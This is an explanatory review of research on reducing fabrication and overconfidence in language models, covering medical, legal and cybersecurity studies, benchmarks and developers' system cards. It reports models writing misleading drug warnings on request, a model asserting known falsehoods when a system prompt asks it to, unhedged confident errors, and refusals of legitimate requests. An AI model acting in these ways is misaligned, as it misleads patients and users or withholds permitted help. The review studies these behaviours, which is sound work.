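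The value of α acts much like a confidence threshold. A higher value makes the model mention more findings, both real and false, so the developer again has to balance missed findings against invented ones. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that a low estimate is safer, though it may lose some of the benefit.

### Requests based on a false premise

A model may also write something false because a user asks for it. In *Wait, but Tylenol is Acetaminophen…*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2024) asked models to write notes warning the public about new side effects of a drug and recommending an alternative that was actually the same drug under another name. Tylenol, for example, is a brand of acetaminophen (paracetamol), so telling people to switch from one to the other makes no sense and could mislead them.

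GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the misleading note every time, and Llama 3 8B did so 94 per cent of the time, even though the models could match the drug names almost perfectly when asked directly. When the prompt told the models to recall both drug names first and allowed them to refuse, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and gave the right reason in 94 per cent of cases. Llama 3 8B also refused much more often, but usually without explaining what was wrong.

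The researchers then trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on 600 of these requests without the hints. The example replies were refusals that OpenAI models had written when given the hints. The training used only imitation, with no rankings or error penalty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the results and agreed with two human reviewers 98 per cent of the time.

| Requests about cancer drugs not used in training | Refused | Refused with the right reason |
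|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, before | 9% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, after | 100% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 18% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, after | 100% | 71% |

Results were similar for writers, performers and places. For example, one request was to tell people that George Orwell's works were forbidden and that they should read Eric Arthur Blair (Orwell's real name) instead. Scores on ten general and medical tests hardly changed.

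Between a fifth and a third of the refusals of cancer-drug requests did not give the right reason, so the models may partly have learned to refuse any request worded this way. To check, Chen and colleagues wrote 20 reasonable requests, some based on real drug recalls, and both models handled all 20 properly. That is reassuring, but a model that wrongly refused one in ten such requests would still pass a test this small about 12 per cent of the time.

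### Treatment plans for infertility

*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of training on the same medical task. The experiments used OpenBioLLM, a medical model with eight billion parameters, and 8,201 patient records from one Chinese hospital. The model had to use a patient's age, hormone levels, scans and history to give a diagnosis, a treatment, a drug regimen and a starting dose of the hormones that stimulate the ovaries, and explain its reasoning.

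The hospital doctors' original decisions served as the correct answers. A language model had written the explanations, following six sample cases that two specialists had prepared. After training the model to imitate these plans, the researchers trained copies of it further with DPO or GRPO. For GRPO they used this reward:

reward = 0.2 × infertility type + 0.3 × treatment + 0.3 × drug regimen + 0.2 × starting dose

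The first three parts score 1 if they match the doctors' choice and 0 if they don't. The dose scores 1 if it is within 25 units of the doctors' choice, 0.5 if it is within 50, and 0 otherwise. A plan with everything else right therefore scores 0.8 whether its dose is 60 units too high or 600. The reward does not depend on the diagnosis or the explanation, and the model gets no credit for saying it is unsure.

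GRPO produced the highest automatic scores, so the researchers ran a blind review comparing it with imitation alone. Specialists in reproductive medicine rated both models' plans for 100 cases, then chose the best among the two models' plans and one based on the hospital's original decision.

| Measure | Imitation only | Imitation, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, automatic | 76.7% | 77.1% |
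| Quality of reasoning, out of 5 | 4.17 | 4.08 |
| Feasibility of treatment, out of 5 | 4.21 | 4.09 |
| Invented or irrelevant content | 18.6% | 15.0% |
| Chosen as best | 51.2% | 26.2% |

The specialists chose the hospital's original plan in the remaining 22.7 per cent of cases. Liu and colleagues call the result an "alignment paradox", because the specialists preferred the simpler model to the one with better automatic scores. Most of the differences are small, however, with accuracy rising by less than half a point and the ratings differing by about a tenth of a point. The final choices differed much more. A likely reason is that GRPO rewarded only the decisions, so the explanations could get worse without lowering the reward.

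The specialists also preferred the model that invented more, though a difference of 3.6 points in 100 cases could be due to chance. If the difference is real, training on these specialists' preferences would have favoured the less truthful model.

DPO did much worse on the initial diagnosis. Each training pair used the hospital's plan as the preferred answer and the model's own plan as the rejected one. After this training, the share of cases in which the model found every diagnosis fell from 16.1 to 4.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues suspect that the two long texts in each pair were so similar that the important differences hardly influenced the training. Banerjee and colleagues had tried to avoid a similar problem by giving less weight to unchanged lines.

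### Confident answers in cybersecurity and finance

Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data Approximates More*, worked on cybersecurity and finance, where expert-labelled data are scarce. They wanted a model to usually be right when it is highly confident, which is a narrower aim than full calibration. People can review the less confident answers. Their method, HyTuning, uses no human rankings and no explicit error penalty.

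HyTuning combines two kinds of training. The model imitates 100 worked answers whose conclusions are known to be correct, and it also earns a reward for being certain of its own answers, including answers to 3,000 questions with no known solution. Rewarding certainty seems like the opposite of ethics tuning, and Ma and colleagues point out that it leads to overconfidence when used alone. They therefore base the size of the reward on whether the model's reasoning makes its answer more probable:

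gain = average over reasoning steps of max(0, log pₜ − log pₜ₋₁)

weight = 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.8 × gain))

Here pₜ is the probability the model gives to its final answer after t steps. If this probability rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 0.9, the gain is 0.64 and the weight is 0.2, so the training is 20 per cent reward for certainty and 80 per cent imitation. If the probability starts at 0.9 and never rises, the weight is 0 and the training is all imitation.

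This safeguard works only when a question has a worked answer. Nearly all of the 3,000 other questions lack one, so the reward for certainty applies to them in full.

The main test was CyberMetric-500, a set of 500 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The researchers estimated confidence from how much the model's answers varied when it answered repeatedly, and looked at the 25 answers with the highest confidence:

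| Training of Qwen2.5 3B | Wrong among the 25 most confident answers |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Reward for right answers (GRPO) | 11 |
| Imitating worked answers | 8 |
| Reward for certainty | 7 |
| HyTuning | 4 |

HyTuning did best, but 4 wrong answers in 25 is still a lot. With a penalty of 9 points per error, these answers would average −0.6 points (0.84 − 9 × 0.16), so the model would score higher by abstaining on all of them. The sample is also small, so the true error rate for such answers could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 35 per cent. When answers were ranked by a second measure of confidence, the one the training rewards, 3 of the top 25 were wrong, no better than with the reward for certainty alone.

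Ma and colleagues repeated the training with financial examples but reported only accuracy. It rose from 19.5 to 47.1 per cent on one test and from 9.2 to 38.3 per cent on another, so more than half of the answers on each test were still wrong. Without results on confidence, readers cannot tell whether users could have recognized the wrong answers.

### Ethical conduct and factual accuracy

Some medical projects train models in professional ethics, which can improve safety scores without making answers more truthful. *MedSafetyBench* (Han, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) paired harmful medical requests with safe replies, based on the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. Training medical models on these pairs made them safer and preserved their medical performance. But a model that has learned not to help falsify a patient's records may still state the wrong dose of methotrexate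 in reply to an innocent question.

In the Chinese medical ethics project by Jin and colleagues, too, most measures improved, but results on the test that included factual errors stayed unstable. A developer who combined both kinds of result in one safety score could mistake improved behavior for improved factual accuracy.

### Whether training carries over to other fields

The drug-name experiment is the clearest evidence that such training can carry over to new subjects, since models trained on common medicines also refused bad requests about novelists and cities. But every test request contained the same mistake, treating two names for one thing as two things, in almost the same wording. The experiment therefore did not test whether the refusals would transfer to other kinds of error, such as a wrong dose.

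In radiology, training against invented comparisons did not reduce major errors overall. The infertility study found uneven effects even within one clinic. GRPO raised the score for a rare form of embryo testing from 56 to 77, on a 0-to-100 scale that penalizes both missed and mistaken choices, but lowered it from 60 to 54 for standard sperm injection, a far more common treatment.

Ma and colleagues trained a new model for finance, so they did not test whether training in one of their two fields carried over to the other. Among the general experiments, He and colleagues' method worked far better on questions with supporting documents than on questions that required recalling obscure facts.

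Anthropic has studied whether training its models to behave well in one kind of situation carries over to others. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that older Claude models almost stopped misbehaving in a test of fictional dilemmas after learning to advise people on ethical problems. When the researchers instead trained a model on cases similar to the test, its test score improved but its results in separate audits did not. Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only narrow situations. Together, these sources are a reason to test a model on unfamiliar kinds of error as well as unfamiliar subjects, although neither is about fabrication.

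None of the seven main experiments trained a model on legal questions, so it is unclear whether their results apply to invented court decisions. Banerjee and colleagues' method might suit that problem. A program could look up every cited case in a database of decisions, and a language model could then write a second version of the text without the false citations. As in radiology, experts, in this case lawyers, would also need to check whether the rest of the advice had become worse.

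### Sample sizes, judges and patients

The tests with expert judges covered 140 questions, 33 X-ray cases and 100 infertility cases. Samples of this size can reveal large changes in common faults, such as the fall in Med-PaLM's omissions, but the errors that matter most in ethics tuning are probably rare. If training halved the share of answers with a life-threatening error, from 2 to 1 per cent, experts would need to check about 2,300 answers from each model to give researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level.

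Automatic judges make large tests practical, but several of these experiments used closely related tools for training and testing. GPT-4 edited the X-ray reports used for training and one of the two sets of test reports. Hein and colleagues used GREEN both to choose training pairs and to score the results, so they added a separate measure. Chen and colleagues did more to avoid this overlap by using a grader from a different company and checking its work by hand.

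Except for Med-PaLM, most of these models were small (three to eight billion parameters) and much weaker than current ones. Stronger models make fewer simple mistakes, so this training could have different benefits and side effects for them.

No patient received care based on these models' answers. Med-PaLM's raters had to imagine what might happen if someone followed its advice, and Singhal and colleagues warn that doctors often disagree about how severe a harm is. In the infertility study, a plan counted as correct if it matched the doctors' original decision, whether or not the treatment had worked.

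## Tests of released models

Tests of released models show what users get, and these models are much larger than those in most training experiments. But the tests rarely show what rankings contribute, because a developer may change the pretraining data, network size, example answers, rewards and computing time per answer from one model to the next. If the new model invents fewer citations, any of these changes could be the reason. Isolating the effect of ranking would require testing the same model with and without the ranking stage, and developers seldom publish both results.

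### InstructGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI did publish results by stage for InstructGPT. These figures, from the company's 2022 announcement, combine several model sizes, so they differ slightly from those of Ouyang and colleagues given earlier:

| Stage | Answers with made-up material | Score on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41% | 22% |
| After training on example answers | 8% | 21% |
| After RLHF | 17% | 41% |

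Training on example answers reduced the rate of made-up material, but the rate rose again after RLHF, possibly because the rankers who labelled the training data put helpfulness above truth. But only RLHF improved results on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding fabrication on open questions, and 29 points higher when the prompt supplied the relevant text. GPT-4 was also a more capable pretrained model, so these gains are weak evidence of how much human rankings helped.

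OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. The average exam score barely changed, going from 73.7 to 74.0 per cent. But calibration error, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.

### Six newer models before and after tuning

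Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, made a similar comparison with six models that anyone can download, two each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They took the probabilities each model gave to the four options in MMLU questions as its confidence. They tested the tuned versions both with a plain prompt and in the chat format that users normally meet. These are the averages:

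| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 68.1% | 6.2 points |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 71.8% | 19.3 points |
| Tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 22.0 points |

With a plain prompt, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1. Calibration got worse in all six models, by anywhere from 2 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 32 points in Gemma 3 4B. In each family, it worsened less in the larger model. The tuned versions had usually been trained with both example answers and RLHF, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

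Users don't see these probabilities, so the researchers also showed the models one option at a time and asked for a percentage. The average calibration error was 39 points for the pretrained versions and 61 points for the tuned ones in chat format. Three of the four options are always wrong, so a model that gives every option a high percentage scores very badly.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then presented the same options either as the model's own reply or as the user's suggestion. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on the measure. A developer can therefore reduce overconfidence without retraining by copying an answer into a user's message before asking the model how sure it is. Calibration error was 10 to 26 points lower with this method.

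### Developers' own reports

Developers often release a model with a system card, a document describing their own tests of it. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. It gives more right and more wrong answers, and its net score is slightly lower.

A lower confidence threshold would have this effect even if the model had learned nothing new. Whether the change matters depends on the penalty for errors. The two models score nearly the same with a penalty of one point per error, but Mythos 5.1 would fall further behind with a penalty of nine.

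Anthropic also found that when Mythos 5.1 judged the harm to be low, it more often followed system prompts (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) that told it to assert things it could recognize as false. A test of factual knowledge would not detect this problem, because the model can give the right answer.

Anthropic reports much less hallucination and sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6. It adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, a name that suggests needless discouragement. On one set of cybersecurity tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones.

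Outsiders can find such reports hard to interpret. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes a disclaimer in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". Effort is a setting that controls how much computing a model uses on an answer. Reporting the best result from several settings can overstate a model's performance, since a user gets the result of only one. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the system card did not always explain the evaluations properly. Later in September 2026, OpenAI (2026) revised the card's health scores because it had misconfigured the test.

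### Health answers and physicians' rubrics

HealthBench is a test that OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The model being tested writes the next reply in each conversation, and GPT-4.1 scores the reply against the physicians' rubric for that conversation, as HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains.

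The roughly 48,000 criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, context and following instructions. GPT-4.1, the grader, agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 and o3 both outscored physicians' own replies, so the grader was also one of the models that beat the physicians. The physicians may also have lost points for brevity, since a short reply meets fewer criteria.

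A reply can score well on HealthBench and still contain a dangerous statement. Suppose a rubric offers 50 points and deducts 8 for recommending daily methotrexate. A long reply that earns 40 points but loses 8 for this error scores 64 per cent, while a short, safe reply that earns 25 points scores 50 per cent. A developer who trained on these totals would reward the dangerous reply more than the safe one.

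A related test, HealthBench Hallu, looks at false statements directly by measuring how often a check refutes a model's claims. Wizwand's *Hallucination Suppression on HealthBench Hallu*, a collection of published results, lists Baichuan-M3, a medical model from China, with and without reinforcement learning aimed at factual accuracy:

| Model | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3, without this training | 4.68% | 3.64% |
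| Baichuan-M3, with this training | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 2.37% | 2.78% |

This comparison comes closer than most to isolating the effect of a penalty for fabrication in a released model, and refuted claims fell by almost half. However, the training targeted factual accuracy, so the result does not show that human rankings would have worked as well. The percentages also do not measure how severe each false claim was or what the answers left out.

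OpenAI has since released a harder test, HealthBench Professional, based on tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. It covers advice on patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. According to Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional*, three or more physicians wrote and revised the rubric for each example, and OpenAI chose examples that were difficult for its own best models. Onyeije (2026), summarizing the results for medical staff, writes that GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for clinicians, outscored the physicians, with the largest gains in documentation and research. The largest gains were therefore not in advice on patient care, where an invented dose does the most damage.

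OpenAI has also reported on GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model for free users of ChatGPT. Physicians found that its answers missed fewer warning signs, and less often failed to refer people to care, than answers from older models or from physicians, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*. Dataconomy reports that the share of health answers flagged for factual problems in live use fell by 71 per cent over two months.

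Live monitoring has the advantage of covering questions people really ask. But a 71 per cent fall does not show how common the problems still are, since the rate could have fallen from 10 per cent to 2.9 per cent or from 1 per cent to 0.29 per cent. The figure also leaves out any problems the monitor misses, such as a plausible but wrong dose.

### Guessing when the answer is missing

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including health and law. The main score adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50 per cent likely to be right.

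The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The formula excludes right answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give a fully correct one. Most people would expect a hallucination rate to be the share of all answers that are wrong.

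In October 2026, the rate was 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, it was 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Yet Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy on the same test, behind Claude Fable 5.2. The model answers many questions correctly, but usually guesses at the rest.

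Three invented models show how little the rate reveals on its own. Each answers 100 questions, and the last two columns subtract 1 or 9 points for every error:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Hallucination rate | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a lot, guesses | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 68 | −28 |
| Knows a lot, abstains | 75 | 1 | 24 | 4% | 74 | 66 |
| Knows little, abstains | 5 | 4 | 91 | 4% | 1 | −31 |

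The second and third models have the same hallucination rate, but only the second is useful. Real results include similar cases. Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, has a published accuracy of 79 per cent and a net score of 67, which imply that it got about 12 per cent of questions wrong. Dividing that 12 per cent by the 21 per cent it did not get right gives a hallucination rate of about 57 per cent. The tiny model LFM3-1.7B had a rate of only 8 per cent. Earlier in 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1 per cent, for another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B.

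The rate can get worse even when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its rate is 50 per cent, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. If a later version also answers the 20 abstained questions correctly, it gets 80 right and 20 wrong, and the rate rises to 100 per cent with no new errors. For high-stakes use, developers should look at wrong answers as a share of all questions, along with how often the model answers.

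The effort setting can also affect a model's rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11 per cent at high effort, but a later listing from Artificial Analysis gives 4 per cent at medium effort. More computing may help a model find an answer, but it may also make the model more likely to guess.

The figures have changed quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, one of the leaders at that time, had 54 per cent accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88 per cent. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92 per cent for its predecessor, and a modest rise in accuracy. In October, the company removed questions that had become too easy, so these older rates are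 not comparable with the newer ones.

The fall from 92 to 51 per cent, with only slightly better accuracy, suggests that OpenAI changed how readily the model guesses and did not simply teach it more facts. Rankings, rubrics, automatic rewards or a different prompt could each have caused this.

Kalai and colleagues complained that leaderboards give no credit for abstaining, but that is now less true. Raschka explains in *AA Intelligence Index* that accuracy on this test counts for 10 per cent of the company's overall ranking of models, and avoiding hallucination for 5 per cent.

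Artificial Analysis also runs a 120-task test of legal work, in which an answer with any material hallucination gets no credit. This strongly favours work without hallucinations over work that includes, say, an invented case. But a model that declines a task presumably gets no credit either, so fabricating still scores no worse than abstaining.

### Whether the wording warns the user

Chatbot users usually see only the wording of an answer, not probabilities or a hallucination rate. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether that wording signals errors. They put 142 factual questions to five models with downloadable weights, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 31B. Each question had a complete version and one that lacked a key detail. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

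The models answered almost all of the complete questions, and 39.1 per cent of those answers were wrong. When a question was missing a detail, they asked for clarification or declined 33.7 per cent of the time. They answered the rest and got 52.0 per cent of those answers wrong. Only 5.7 per cent of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing detail or stated what the model had assumed.

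Across both versions, 75.3 per cent of wrong answers contained no hedge. The share ranged from 60.8 per cent for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5 per cent for Nemotron 3 Super. Among wrong answers to complete questions, 77.7 per cent had no hedge, so the missing details do not explain the lack of hedging.

The models did hedge more when they were wrong (24.7 per cent of answers) than when they were right (11.1 per cent). But this was a weak signal:

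| Wording | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Hedged | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 40.2% |

A user who believed only the unhedged answers would still have been wrong two times in five. The wording scored 0.56 on the AUC scale used earlier, where 0.5 is chance.

Most of these errors were stated plainly, and only 2.1 per cent of wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". The researchers had told the models to answer "accurately and concisely" and used the lowest reasoning settings, which may have discouraged caveats and made errors more common. Many questions came from tests designed to be difficult or misleading, so the error rates do not show how often the models are wrong in everyday use. The weak link between hedging and error is the more important result. Ethics tuning should strengthen that link, which adding more hedges to every answer would not do.

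### General and medical models

In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) compared seven general models with four trained on medical text and found that the medical models hallucinated more. The median share of answers free of hallucination was 76.6 per cent for the general models and 51.3 per cent for the medical ones. Letting models reason step by step or search for information reduced hallucination but did not eliminate it.

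The comparison does not show that medical training causes fabrication. Medical models often start from smaller or older general models, so the general models may have done better because they were more capable to begin with.

*An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* provides a fairer comparison. It tests Google's MedGemma 4B, a medical model, against Gemma 3 4B, a general model of the same size. Three physicians rated the answers to each open-ended medical question and found factual errors in 15.4 per cent of MedGemma's answers and 18.5 per cent of Gemma's.

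*MedVH* tested models that interpret medical images and found that specialized models hallucinated more than general ones, even though they did better on standard medical tasks. The specialized models had received extra training on small datasets, which may teach a model the style and typical content of medical answers without teaching it to recognize when it lacks the evidence for one. Better scores on medical exams are therefore weak evidence that a model fabricates less.

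### Harm from what an answer leaves out

All of these measures of fabrication look at what a model states. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, also measured what it leaves out. NOHARM is a test based on real questions that doctors at Stanford sent to specialists, rewritten to protect patients' identities. It has 100 main cases in ten specialties, and ten variants of each with changes that should not affect the advice. The scoring works like this:

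1. Eight language models suggested good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Physicians merged and checked the suggestions, leaving 4,249 actions.
2. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. An action rated 7 or more belongs in the advice, and one rated 3 or less does not.
3. The ends of the scale mark severe harm. Leaving out an action rated 9 could severely harm the patient, and so could recommending one rated 1. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way.
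4. An AI grader compared each model's advice with the list. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (kappa of 0.80 and 0.78).

The main results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Across all systems, omissions accounted for more than 80 per cent of the severe errors.

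Wu and colleagues also calculated that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, more than any of the systems. A measure that penalized only harmful statements would give doing nothing a perfect score. The 37 per cent figure, based on physicians' ratings, estimates the harm of abstaining described in the theory of penalties.

A penalty on false statements could fail to reduce the total number of severe errors, because these include omissions as well as harmful recommendations. Suppose a model makes 100 severe errors, of which 80 are omissions and 20 are harmful recommendations. A penalty that removed every harmful recommendation would still leave the 80 omissions. If the penalty only halved the harmful recommendations and made the model cautious enough to leave out ten more essential actions, the total would still be 100.

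The figure of 80 per cent probably overstates the problem. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the grader was very strict, often counting an action as missing if the advice only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of its task, though its instructions could include them. But even if half of the 80 omissions in the example were not real errors, omissions would still be most of the errors, at 40 of the remaining 60.

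The balance will also differ with the question. NOHARM requires a complete plan, so a model can leave out many things. If a patient asks only for the usual dose of methotrexate, a wrong number may be the greater danger.

A smaller test of medical advice, *IatroBench* (2026), also found more harm from omissions than from statements. It gave each answer separate scores for the two kinds of harm, with higher numbers meaning greater harm. These are the averages for four of the six models:

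| Model | Harm from statements | Harm from omissions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.09 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.60 | 2.28 |
| Mistral Large | 0.61 | 0.86 |

GPT-5.2 made the fewest harmful statements of these four models but omitted more important information than Mistral Large. A developer who looked only at statements would prefer GPT-5.2 by a wide margin. But Claude Opus did well on both measures and Llama 4 Maverick did badly on both, so a model does not have to trade one kind of harm for the other. Claude Opus was also the judge that produced these scores, which may have improved its own result.

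Fairly simple changes can reduce omissions. In NOHARM, prompts that encouraged complete advice improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse, perhaps because those tools already had carefully written instructions. In ethics tuning, physicians' rubrics could deduct points for each essential warning an answer leaves out.

### Scoring fabrications by risk

Most tests of fabrication also treat a wrong date and a wrong dose as equal errors. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes scoring medical answers by how much damage they could do if someone acted on them. A program searches an answer for risky wording, such as instructions to start or stop a drug, doses, advice about emergency care and names of dangerous medicines. Each pattern has a weight that Doshi set by hand, and the score is:

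risk = (sum of the weights of patterns found) / (1 + log(1 + length in tokens))

Suppose an answer contains patterns with weights of 2 and 1. It scores 3 / (1 + 3.04) = 0.74 if it is 20 tokens long, and 0.48 if it is 200 tokens long. Dividing by the logarithm of length stops long answers from scoring high just because they contain more words, but padding then makes the same dangerous instruction look safer.

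A second measure compares the meaning of the answer with that of the question, to find risky advice that has little to do with what the patient asked. In a trial with 200 invented patient questions, three versions of Google's FLAN-T5, an older and much smaller kind of model, had quite different risk profiles. The largest version gave instructions about treatment in 31 per cent of answers and used urgent wording, such as advice to go to an emergency room, in 33.5 per cent. For the middle-sized version, the figures were 2.5 and 2 per cent.

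The program does not check whether this advice is correct. It could give the same score to "take methotrexate once a week" and "take methotrexate every day", both of which are relevant to a question about the dose. Telling someone with chest pain to go to hospital raises the score, although failing to say so could be fatal. Doshi intends the score only for comparing models and warns that it does not measure correctness or patient outcomes. If the score were used as a penalty in training, it would discourage the urgent advice that NOHARM counts as harmful to omit.

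A developer could instead use the score to choose which answers a specialist checks first. The specialist would judge whether the risky statement was true and how much harm it could do. NOHARM already includes such judgements, because physicians rated each action for a particular patient. That took 29 physicians and 12,747 ratings for 100 main cases.

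## What happens when people use the answers

An incorrect dose in a model's answer harms no one until someone acts on it, so scoring the answers can only suggest how much harm the model will do. A hedge is useful if it makes people reject wrong answers, but it may just make them reject more answers, whether right or wrong.

### Hedges and reliance on wrong answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested this with 404 American crowdworkers, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could consult any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot. Half of these answers were wrong. One group saw no hedges. The other two saw hedges on half of the answers, worded either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in general terms ("It's not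 clear, but…"). These are the researchers' estimates:

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| General hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

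First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI by 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by 9 points, and both differences were statistically significant. General hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. The last two columns come from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that people who saw first-person hedges followed fewer wrong answers and no fewer right ones.

The hedges seem to have worked by prompting people to check the answers. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web for 34 per cent of hedged answers and 23 per cent of unhedged ones. The hedges could not show readers which answers were wrong, because the researchers had placed them without regard to correctness.

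The results look less favourable when hedged and unhedged answers are compared within a group. A general hedge lowered participants' accuracy from 94.8 to 83.1 per cent when the AI was right and raised it from 32.8 to 48.0 per cent when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy therefore rises if half of the answers are wrong. But if the effects stayed the same size, hedges placed this way would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 57 per cent of the time, or around 70 per cent for first-person hedges. A model that is usually right therefore has to concentrate its hedges on the answers most likely to be wrong.

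Many people still relied too much on the AI when it hedged. When the AI was wrong, people who saw first-person hedges were right less than half the time, while people who answered without AI were right 65 per cent of the time. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges). This gives some support to the commercial objection that users would abandon a chatbot that keeps expressing doubt.

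### When readers cannot check

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants read three language models' answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They had little else to judge by. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal probabilities did much better, at about 0.75 to 0.78, so the models had useful information that their explanations left out.

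In a second set of experiments, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident in an answer when the phrase expressed more certainty. The researchers then kept only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, which simulates a model that hedges accurately. In these cases, readers' confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

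Yet participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across these experiments, they chose the AI's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, and were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the AI on the same questions.

These results may differ from those of Kim and colleagues because Kim's participants could search the web. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a similar finding. When an AI displayed its confidence, people accepted its less confident recommendations less often, but their decisions did not improve because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. The paper also cites evidence that hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy.

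When an AI hedges or declines to answer, its response is more useful if it also refers the person to an expert, for example by advising them to ask a pharmacist before taking any methotrexate.

### The wording and display of doubt

Small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
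|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

At 4 per cent, a hedge has almost the same effect as an abstention. OpenAI's published order ranks a hedged right answer above no answer, but a user who disregards the hedged answer benefits about equally from either. Developers who train a model to hedge therefore have to choose phrases that people interpret as roughly the right probability.

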